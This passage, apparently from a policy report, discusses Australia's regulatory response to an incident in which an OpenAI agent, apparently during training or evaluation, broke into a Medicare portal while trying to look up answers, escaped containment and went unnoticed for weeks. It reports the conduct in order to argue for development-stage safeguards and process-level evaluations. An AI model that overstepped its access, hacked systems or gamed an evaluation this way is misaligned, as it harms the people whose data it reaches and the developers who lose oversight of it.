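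A pre-release test could not have prevented the Australian incident, because the model had not been released. OpenAI's account of models trying to look up answers suggests that the agent broke into the portal during the company's own training or evaluation. Containment failed. The agent lacked normal safeguards but had access to the open internet, and nobody noticed for weeks what it did there. Duties that start when a model reaches the market, including most of those in the EU's chapter on models, apply too late for such an incident.

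Australia has proposed six duties, according to the news site Arab48 (2026), which drew on the Associated Press. The first is to protect models during development as well as operation. The others are to identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, notify the authorities quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with revised standards. As described, these would be model-level duties in a country with no frontier developer, though Australia has not yet published a bill.

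Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*) that evaluations should examine how agents reach their results as well as the results. A test that checked only whether the agent had found figures on medical spending could have scored the Medicare run as a success.

Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI. Ordinary hacking law generally requires intent, so prosecutors would find this offence easier to use. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the access had broken any Australian law then in force. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia would prosecute a person who did the same. The offence could give a company a reason to contain its agents before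 anything goes wrong, if Australian courts could enforce it against a company based in the United States.
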